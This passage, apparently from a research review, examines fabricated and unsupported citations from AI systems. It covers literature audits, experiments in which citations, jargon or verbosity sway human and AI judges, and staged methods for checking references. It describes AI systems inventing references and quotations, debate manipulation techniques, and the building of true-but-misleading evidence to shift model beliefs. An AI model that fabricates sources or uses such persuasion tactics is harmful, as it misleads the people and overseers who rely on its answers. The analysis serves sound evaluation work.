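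Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". The models may simply have learned to follow instructions. A model that follows instructions but cannot look anything up will produce references on request, even if nobody ever rewarded fake ones. The timing seems to favour this explanation, because most of the increase appeared after training on example answers and before any training on preferences. To settle the matter, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

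The differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. In a sample that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, only about 80 per cent of the citations that the checking procedure labelled fabricated were in fact fabricated. The study included no closed commercial models. It also provides no evidence about misattribution, in which a real work is cited for something it does not say, because the checking model never used that label.

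### What invented references look like

NeurIPS is a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for its 2025 meeting and reported 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their most noticeable fault.

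| Main fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | An article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partly corrupted | 27 | Nine real co-authors credited with a power-systems paper under the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Real identifier for a different paper | 4 | A paper on few-shot learning whose preprint number leads to other authors' work |
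| Unfilled template | 2 | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title with no such work | 1 | An article on how GPT-2 works, apparently credited to a researcher who does write on the subject |

Many of the wholly invented references are more convincing than the one by Smith and Doe. One lists four authors for a paper on recognising objects with event cameras, in the proceedings of a real 2023 conference. The technical terms fit together, but the proceedings contain no such paper.

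Partly corrupted references are harder to classify. One such reference names a real paper on testing how well models reason, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone else and gives the wrong conference, though a reader could still find the paper. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or venue as an ordinary mistake, but counts a reference as fabricated if it pairs a real title with a different work's authors. Studies that classify these errors differently will report different fabrication rates for the same references.

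Ansari argues that the citations got past reviewers because each had more than one fault. A plausible title might come with a working link to an unrelated paper, so that a quick check of either would seem to confirm the reference. That may have helped in some cases, but anyone who read the reference list would have noticed an author called "Firstname Lastname". A simpler explanation is that reviewers seldom check references. Ansari also has no sample of fabricated citations that reviewers caught, which is needed to show what helps a citation get through. Ansari coded the citations alone, and the list of 100 citations came from a company that sells detection.

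A model may not have invented all of these references. One, to a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation, had already appeared in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari suggests that a model learned the error from its training text.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

Two research teams have searched millions of papers for false references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

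A program compared the title of each reference with two large databases of scholarly works and found a match for 95.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini then helped remove items such as news articles and repair badly extracted titles. Finally, the team looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some references had no database match even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share rose above its earlier level, and did not label any single reference as hallucinated. If 1.0 per cent of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4 per cent had none later, they would attribute the difference of 0.4 percentage points to hallucination.

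By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Their data ended in August, and they assumed the trend continued through December. The excess came from many papers with a few such citations each, and most of the other references in those papers were real.

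Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the part of PubMed Central that anyone may download and analyse. Accounts of the letter differ on the number of references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains that the 2,471,758 papers contained 125.6 million references, but the team checked only the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

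CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a system that compared each reference with the record its identifier led to. If the two did not match, the system searched for the cited work in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. It classified the reference as an ordinary error if the work turned up under a different identifier, and as fabricated if the work turned up nowhere. The review found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

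The letter measures the increase by both the share of papers affected and the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The second figure is higher because some papers contain several.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (22 per 10,000) | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
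| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and others reported a twelvefold rise, which was in the number of fabricated references. The share of papers containing them rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

Most of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but in a 2025 article on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fit the article's narrow subject and listed real urologists as its authors. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected articles at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

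The system had a precision of 91 per cent, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated probably exists. Topaz and his colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references it missed.

The two audits give very different rates of fabricated references in biomedicine. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper, so its figure of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 comes to roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central a few months earlier comes to 27 per 10,000, about twenty times as many. Part of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, and invented references often lack one. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real works as fabricated because the databases had become worse at matching them. The true rate could lie between the two figures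 or outside them.

### What the audits cannot show about cause

Neither team observed anyone using a language model, but Zhao and colleagues have indirect evidence. They estimated language model use in each arXiv field from wording typical of AI in abstracts. Fields with higher estimated use had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. However, an author who writes carelessly with AI may also be careless about references in other ways.

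Topaz and his co-workers could not determine the cause. They mention uncritical use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, as possible causes. Changes in which journals the archive indexes may also have contributed. In 2025, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in a single surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references, which suggests a paper mill, though a paper mill may also use a language model.

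In both audits, the steepest rise began in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz's team points to the months journals take to publish a paper. That cannot fully explain the delay, because Zhao and colleagues found similar timing among preprints, which do not wait for a journal. They suggest instead that AI tools that search for literature and insert references came into use around then.

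Automated comparisons can easily mislead about individual references, as hand-checking shows. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers whose listed authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases the printed paper was correct and the error was in the publisher's data. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no such publication and they could show that some of its information was false. At the field's main conference, they confirmed 3 such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The 17 appeared in 2.3 per cent of the 2026 papers. They warn that estimates like those of Zhao and Topaz cannot be attributed to hallucination without similar checking.

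Language models are still by far the most likely main cause. Few people would invent the title of a paper that anyone can look up, and *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* assumes that people rarely invent whole citations, though it gives no count. A sharp rise in such citations across physics, biology and law at about the same time also requires a shared cause.

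The audits also do not show which models the authors used or how many false references they removed before submitting. The share of false references in published papers is therefore a poor guide for judging how often a particular AI will produce one.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

A system with web search usually turns the question into search terms, receives a list of pages, reads some of their text, writes an answer and attaches links to particular sentences. An error at any of these stages can result in a citation to a real page that does not support the claim.

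In the preservative case, the search might return a review that discusses the preservative but gives no safe dose for adults. The system might read only the abstract of a trial, which describes the preservative as well tolerated by volunteers, and miss the table of headaches further down. Or it might write "safe at up to 5 milligrams per kilogram" because that resembles its training text, then cite the page closest in subject. Each link would open a real page about the right preservative.

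A language model can cite sources much more faithfully when it reads more of each page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model, with 4 billion parameters, as a research agent that searches, reads and writes a cited report. Sources supported 45 per cent of the model's cited claims, and 58 per cent when it was shown more of each source. When the researchers gave it the correct sources instead of letting it search, showing it more text raised the share from 37 to 58 per cent. Having the right pages therefore did not make this model's citations more faithful, and even with more text, the sources did not support about four in ten of its cited claims.

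Larger commercial systems do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from FACT, which tests whether each linked page supports the claim it is cited for. The linked page supported the claim for 78 per cent of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94 per cent from Claude with search. In DRACO, a test of research agents on 100 tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy. The two tests measure different things, so their scores cannot be compared directly.

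Commercial legal research tools also hallucinate, even though they search a database of cases before they answer. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that these tools did so between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

A working link is weak evidence that a source supports the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests 14 models as research agents and scores separately whether a link opens, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the stated fact. Zhao and colleagues looked only for titles that do not exist, but they think that citing real works for claims they do not make is more common and harder to detect.

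People misattribute claims as well. Denny and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of computing education papers, which found that authors sometimes misstated the conclusions of the works they cited. The main difference with AI is quantity, because it can attach dozens of links to a report in minutes.

Even a low error rate per citation can make a report with many citations likely to contain a bad one. Suppose a report makes 20 cited claims and each citation independently has a 94 per cent chance of supporting its claim. The chance that all 20 do is 0.94^20, or about 29 per cent. At 78 per cent per citation, it is under 1 per cent. Real errors probably cluster, which would make a flawless report somewhat more likely. Still, a judge who opens three of the links and finds them sound has learned little about whether the most important citation supports its claim.

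## How citations and expert language sway human and AI judges

The content of a cited source can persuade a judge who opens it and compares it with the claim. A citation may also make an answer seem more credible to a judge who never opens the source. A fabricated citation can do this as easily as a real one, so it matters how often people open sources and how much they trust citations they have not opened.

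### How often people open sources

Wikipedia's rules require that readers be able to check its facts against reliable sources. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how readers used the references on English Wikipedia over four weeks in March and April 2019, leaving out editors and bots. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29 per cent of page views (0.56 per cent on desktop computers and 0.13 per cent on mobile devices). The articles cited 24 million different web addresses, and 93 per cent got no clicks. Readers more often rested the mouse on a footnote to see the reference, but they did this in only 1.4 per cent of page views.

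Many of these clicks were probably not attempts to check a claim. Readers clicked references more than twice as often on short pages as on long ones, and more often on poor articles than on comparable good ones. They were especially likely to click references about births, deaths and marriages. Piccardi and colleagues infer that readers mostly follow a reference when the article lacks the information they want.

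In 2024, Google began to show AI-written summaries, with links to sources, above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reported that they made nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025 and clicked an ordinary search result 8 per cent of the time when a summary appeared, compared with 15 per cent when none did. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reported that they clicked a source inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits.

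These people were not acting as judges, and many probably wanted a quick answer to a question that did not matter much. Someone judging whether a preservative is safe would presumably open more sources. The figures reflect what people do by default, which is the relevant case for ordinary chatbot use.

Low rates of opening sources are also less of a problem for Wikipedia than for a chatbot. At the average rate, about 290 of every 100,000 views of an article would include a click on a reference, and any of those readers could correct a bad reference for everyone else. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, so if that person does not open the source, probably nobody will.

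### Trust in citations that nobody opened

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations alone raise trust. They recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and asked each to enter ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search based on the answer. Others got addresses picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

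Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Having any citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, a small effect equal to roughly a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation. The result is less certain than reported because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

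Participants in Ding and colleagues' study checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10 per cent. Even this overstates how much they checked, because the researchers counted hovering over a citation number as a check. Hovering shows which site an answer cites, but not whether the page supports it.

Ding and colleagues' estimates give little support to their claim that even random citations raised trust. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they found that citations added 0.39 points to trust ratings, but using random citations reduced that gain by 0.27. The remaining gain of about 0.13 could easily be due to chance, given how widely the ratings varied.

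The loss of 0.27 points is hard to explain, because random and relevant citations looked identical until someone hovered over them. When participants checked an answer's random citations, they rated it 7.55 on average, about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. If a tenth of the answers lost 0.6 points each, the overall average would fall by only 0.06. People also did not trust the chatbot less on later questions after checking a random citation. Most of the 0.27 probably reflects chance differences between the two groups of participants. If so, the overall 0.4 points is the best estimate of what an unchecked citation adds, relevant or not.

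People who checked citations also gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check. That is plausible, but the experiment did not assign anyone to check citations, so checking may instead have lowered their trust.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a larger and more natural set of judgements in *Search Arena*. Users put their own questions to pairs of AI systems with web search and could vote for the better answer. The researchers collected over 24,000 of these conversations and about 12,000 votes. The number of citations influenced which answers users preferred, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Users also generally preferred answers that cited community-driven platforms.

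The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether more citations help. This may be because Ding's participants saw one answer at a time, while a Search Arena user could see that one answer had two links and the other had eight. However, the number of citations in Search Arena was not randomized, so answers with more links may have been better in other respects. Training on Search Arena votes would still reward a model for adding links, even to pages that do not support its claims.

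### Expert language in a debate

In debate, an opponent has a reason to point out that a citation is irrelevant or that technical language adds nothing. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style still influences human judges. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each AI spoke three times and had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judges had not read.

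Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways, sometimes for the AI accusing the culprit and sometimes for its opponent:

- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to cling to the first information they receive;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon, meaning technical or legal-sounding language that adds no information;
- verbosity, or greater length.

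This produced 64 manipulated debates and 4 unmanipulated ones. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate. Across all four manipulations, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59 per cent when it was manipulated and about 41 per cent when its opponent was. The manipulations helped a side whether it was right or wrong, so they did not consistently favour truth or falsehood.

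| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (percentage points) | 95 per cent confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant on its own. The p-value for jargon means that if jargon had no effect, chance would still produce a shift at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. The confidence interval runs from a small shift against the side using jargon to a shift of almost 18 points in its favour. It would therefore be wrong to cite this experiment as evidence that expert language does or does not sway debate judges.

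The reason is the small number of judges per manipulation. The researchers planned for 80 people to judge debates with jargon, then excluded some for careless reading. With so few judges, an effect would have to be about 11 points to reach significance. By a standard calculation, they would need four to five times as many to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 7 points. The overall figure of 8.6 doesn't establish that jargon has an effect, because it is an average that would be much the same if jargon did nothing and the other three manipulations did slightly more. A test for differences between the four found none, but with samples this small it could have detected only very large ones.

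Before the experiment, six language models judged every manipulated debate. The researchers kept a debate only if the manipulation changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. They had the rest rewritten. This screening may have selected unusually effective manipulations, so ordinary jargon or padding could have a smaller effect than the one measured.

The opponent's speeches also stayed as they were in the original debate, so an AI facing a page of empty legal terms could not point out that they were empty. The experiment shows that judges can be swayed even when they hear both sides, but it does not test whether an opponent can undo the manipulation by attacking it, which debate relies on.

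After giving a verdict, judges answered questions about bias. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped the 88 resist it, but some may have called a side biased only because they had already rejected it.

Liu and colleagues analysed written explanations from 242 judges. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for those who did not. This fits the idea that judges do better when they look past presentation. However, the judges chose what to focus on, and physical evidence may have been more useful in the easier stories.

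### Whether AI judges defer to cited authorities

An AI judge is cheaper than a person and can judge thousands of debates, but it may react to authority differently. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' predictions of which arguments would change someone's mind with records of which ones did. The predictions matched the records only slightly. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional appeal.

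Early tests of AI judges attached invented authorities to answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a language model made up a book on the subject, with a random surname, year and page number. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a stronger manipulation. A model adds academic jargon and one or two invented citations, such as "a 2024 Stanford study published in Nature", to a wrong answer. It also rewrites the right answer to sound casual and unsure. A judge that switches to the wrong answer could therefore be reacting to the hesitant tone of the right one rather than to the invented study.

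Other work suggests that models do defer to apparent expertise. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) describes a study by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models accepted claims more readily from sources that called themselves experts, even when the claims were wrong. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), AI systems wrote false evidence for real misinformation and revised it repeatedly to make it more convincing. After five rounds, models' belief in the misinformation had risen by an average of 87.3 per cent. In a related test, a single piece of evidence revised three times substantially raised GPT-5's belief. The models in these tests could read the evidence, so they may have been responding to its content as well as its apparent source.

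The largest of these tests measured the effect of a citation without any such content. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims about law, medicine, science and general knowledge. Each claim came with a real citation, an invented one or none. The citations gave only an author, publication and year. Another model, which had the correct answers, labelled whether each response was an error.

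Every model made more errors on true claims when given an invented citation. If the models simply deferred to citations, they would have accepted more claims, whether true or false, and so made fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones.

| Model | Errors on true claims with an invented citation | Increase over no citation (percentage points) | Errors on false claims with an invented citation |
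|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure to reason well under pressure from authority. For the first three models in the table, distrust of the citations seems a better explanation. These models' errors on true claims increased the most, while their errors on false claims fell. Both changes would follow if a doubtful citation led the models to reject the claim. Khurana and colleagues also suggest that citations may prompt closer scrutiny in some model families and act as an endorsement in others.

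This distrust is also a mistake, because a missing trial is not evidence that the preservative is dangerous. If a model rejects a true claim because its citation looks wrong, a dishonest debater could discredit a good argument by attaching a bad reference to it.

Some of the errors may be responses in which the model accepted a true claim but vouched for the invented source, because the grading model gave each response only a yes-or-no label that did not separate these from rejections. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. For general knowledge, though, the "real" citations were to works on other subjects, because the claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic references. None of the seven was a leading model, and larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones.

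The prestige of the cited publication made no consistent difference. An invented reference to an obscure journal had about as much effect as an invented reference to *Nature*. The wording of the citation mattered more than the prestige of its source. Opening a claim with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, and giving only a name and year was the least harmful in six. A test that uses a single citation format could therefore make a model look easily swayed or fairly resistant, depending on the format.

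### Misleading a judge with true evidence

Opening every source and confirming every quotation would protect a judge from invented authorities, but not from someone who selects true statements to suggest a false conclusion. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, define this kind of deception precisely. Each piece of evidence must be true by itself, yet together the pieces must make a fabricated account seem more probable than the true one:

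P(fabricated account | evidence) > P(true account | evidence)

A judge can guard against selective citation by considering how the facts were chosen. Someone who wants to support a claim will look for favourable facts whether or not the claim is true. If a large collection of posts or papers would contain such facts either way, finding them is weak evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

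Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 14 language models, but not on people, in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They used 1,090 rumours from six news events, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. One AI drafted an account from true material, another split it into a sequence of social media posts, and a third checked the facts and asked for changes. The posts never stated the rumour as an established fact. A model then read the posts, reported its conclusions and decided whether they supported the rumour.

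In the Sydney case, the posts described people visible through the café windows and then mentioned a count of 13. The model concluded with a confidence of 0.88 that there were 13 hostages, although the posts had not established that everyone counted was a hostage. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. Because a rumour is unconfirmed and may turn out to be true, this figure measures how often models accepted claims without enough evidence, not how often they believed false ones.

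How the posts were constructed made a large difference. Models accepted 77 per cent of rumours about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* when the posts came from the full procedure, compared with 27 per cent when a single AI wrote them from one instruction. The researchers also tested six models whose probabilities they could read directly, removing the post that raised belief most by itself. This reversed the verdict in 15.5 per cent of cases, compared with 4.8 per cent when they removed another post at random. Much of the effect therefore came from the combination of posts, which a judge who checks them one at a time would miss.

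Adding more AI readers did not solve the problem. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted between 60 and 75 per cent of the rumours, depending on the type of model. An AI judge that saw the original posts and all five reports accepted between 58 and 70 per cent. None of these judges heard from an opponent who could have shown them the omitted posts or pointed out the missing step.

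Hu and colleagues had more success with a program that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. Giving four models the program's result improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. One weakness is that sound conclusions often rest on several sources together. When the researchers used the same procedure to build posts around claims that were not rumours, the program found a post that directly established the claim in only 39 per cent of cases.

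## Checking a citation in stages, and what each check leaves open

A judge who doesn't want to be swayed by a citation's appearance can check it. Each of the four questions about the preservative trial corresponds to a check with its own input and result.

| Check | What goes in | What the checker does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Title, authors, journal, year, identifier | Searches databases of published works and compares the details | Found, not found, or found with different details |
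| Quotation match | The quoted words and the text of the work | Searches the text for the words | Present, with the page, or absent |
| Support | The claim and the relevant passages | Compares what they mean | Supported, partly supported or unsupported |
| Soundness | The whole work and what others have since published | Looks for retractions, contrary findings and signs of false data | More or less confidence in the work |

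Software can do most of the source lookup and nearly all of the quotation matching. Judging whether the source supports the claim takes interpretation, and so does judging whether the source is sound. For soundness, the judge also has to take people's word again.

### Looking the work up

A lookup tool splits a reference into its parts, searches for them in databases such as Crossref, where publishers register their articles, and measures how closely the best record matches. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (July 2026) tested five of these tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 71 valid and 33 with problems, such as a wrong title, the wrong authors or no traceable work.

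| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Valid references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

A pass from RefChecker is much stronger evidence than a warning. It passed 49 per cent of the valid references and 3 per cent of the problem ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 16 in favour of the reference being valid. It flagged 97 per cent of the problem references but also 51 per cent of the valid ones, so a warning has a ratio of only about 2 in favour of a problem. HalRef flagged valid references slightly more often than problem ones, so its warnings were not evidence of a problem on this test. The sample is small, and RefChecker's ratio of 16 would have halved if it had passed one more problem reference.

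Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to misread references in PDF files, incomplete records and gaps in database coverage. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only three collections, which mainly cover computing, physics and mathematics. A real preservative trial in a toxicology journal would probably be in none of them. A paywall matters less at this stage, because databases list titles and authors even for articles that only subscribers can read.

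Fabricated references get through when they resemble real papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that missed six false references, all with titles nearly identical to real ones. Two also had matching authors. In two others, the tool could not extract any authors, so it used the title score as the author score.

More elaborate systems make fewer errors. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built one that reads each reference from the PDF and checks it against references it has already verified. If it finds no close match, it searches the web and then, if necessary, Google Scholar and publishers' pages. They tested it on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of which were false. It missed 5 per cent of the false references and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the real ones, and it took about 11 seconds for every ten references. GPTZero's commercial tool missed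 28 per cent of the false references and wrongly flagged 47 per cent of the real ones.

The team that built the system also labelled the test references, so an outside test would be more convincing. The results also depended heavily on tidy data. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 48 per cent of the real references from manuscripts, but none of the 3,586 real references in a second test set, which came from clean bibliographic files.

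When false references are rare, even a false alarm rate of 5 per cent can make most warnings wrong. Suppose 100 references in 10,000 are false. A system with CiteAudit's error rates would flag about 95 of them along with about 510 real ones, so only about one warning in six would be right. A judge should therefore treat "not found" as a reason to look further. CiteAudit labels references only as real or fake, while *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) sorts them into three classes, because the right response depends on which detail is wrong and whether anyone can verify the error externally.

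### Matching the quoted words

Once the judge has the text, searching it for a quotation takes almost no effort. A program can ignore differences in spacing and look for the exact words, then for close variants in case a scan has garbled a letter. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a matcher of this kind to trace sentences selected by a language model to their source papers. It located more than 99.9 per cent of them.

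Getting the text can be harder. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that a program assigned to read 32 citations in context could confirm only 24, mainly because publishers' websites blocked it. If nobody can open the article, the quotation remains unchecked, but it may still be accurate.

A language model is a poor substitute for a text search. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, changed the page numbers in real legal citations and asked models whether the new page supported the statement. One citation quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". GPT-5 accepted a substituted page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. In 92 per cent of the altered citations with quotations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited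 page, so a text search would have caught the error.

The search has to cover the cited page itself, since in Verma's test the words often appeared elsewhere in the same judgment. It also finds only exact words, so a judge has to ask the AI for a quotation instead of a paraphrase. In some debate experiments, software runs this check and judges see only the quotations that pass. A match doesn't show how the source uses the words. The trial report might contain the sentence "no ill effects occurred at this dose" in a description of an earlier study that its authors go on to criticise.

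### Judging whether the passage supports the claim

To test support, the checker has to compare meanings. The method that He and colleagues developed has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the claim so that it contains only what this citation is supposed to back. If the AI wrote that the preservative, "popular since the 1970s", is safe at 5 milligrams, the model would drop the history.
2. A model reads the whole cited paper and selects up to ten sentences that bear on the claim.
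3. Another model labels the citation accurate, a minor error or a major error. A minor error is a claim that has some basis in the paper but goes beyond it.

The method costs about 1.2 US cents per citation, mostly for reading the paper. He and colleagues tested it on 144 citations in library and information science. They scored it by macro F1, which measures how completely and correctly a system assigns each label, averaged over the three labels, with 1 as a perfect score. The best automatic version scored 0.69, and the best version using claims and evidence prepared by people scored 0.75. The 0.69 is probably a little too high, because it is the best of many combinations tried on the same 144 citations. The researchers recommend the method for screening, with experts reviewing the citations it flags.

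Verma gives plainer error rates for fourteen configurations of models that were current in early 2026 or older. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the errors. When he changed only the cited page, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in lawyers' briefs. They often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. Some of the changed pages may have supported the statement by chance, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

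Models that caught more wrong page numbers often rejected more valid citations too. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 per cent of the wrong pages and wrongly rejected 4 per cent of valid citations. GPT-4o caught 61 per cent but wrongly rejected 35 per cent. If a judge thinks a page number is as likely to be wrong as right, an acceptance from either model should raise the judge's confidence that it is right only from 50 to just over 60 per cent. Telling the models to check the page itself helped them catch more errors but also made them reject more valid citations.

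Other tests give better results. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system for checking citations to particular pages of long documents. The system detected 97.3 to 98.6 per cent of the errors that human annotators had confirmed, and every error it missed was a partly supported claim. These are also the claims a judge would most like help with. For example, a trial in healthy adults might be cited to show that the preservative is safe for "people", but it doesn't support that claim for children or the sick.

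Checkers also reject good citations. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which five checkers had failed to recognise a supported claim. In 91.3 per cent of them, the checker either had never retrieved the supporting passage or had required a detail, such as an exact count, that the passage did not repeat.

The measured rate of unsupported citations for the same AI can vary widely with the strictness of the checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers. The most lenient found about 3 per cent of citations unsupported and the strictest up to about 18 per cent. In a comparison of three checkers, one accepted as supported 60 to 80 per cent of the citations that another had flagged. Much of the higher figure came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. A published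 rate of unsupported citations therefore means little without the name of the checker.

Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which people compared about 32,000 medical citations with their sources. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of the citations were wrong in some way and 8.0 per cent seriously wrong, with no improvement since the 1980s. In the seven studies that reported it, agreement between readers averaged 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators whose labels He and colleagues used agreed at about 0.75. So two careful people will sometimes disagree about what counts as support for a claim, and better software cannot remove that disagreement.

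### Judging whether the work is sound

A passage can fully support a false claim. Goo and colleagues compared one checker's verdicts with the yes-or-no conclusions of 843 medical studies and found that the two agreed about as often as they would by chance. The researchers had expected this, because the checker tests only whether a passage supports a statement.

To check whether a paper is sound, a judge should also look up whether the journal has retracted it, using a database and not a model that cannot search. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three such models about 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that 82 to 88 per cent of them had not been retracted. One likely reason is their training text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that one collection of training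 papers contains about 12,000 retracted ones, and for 79 per cent of a sample, nothing else in the collection mentioned the retraction.

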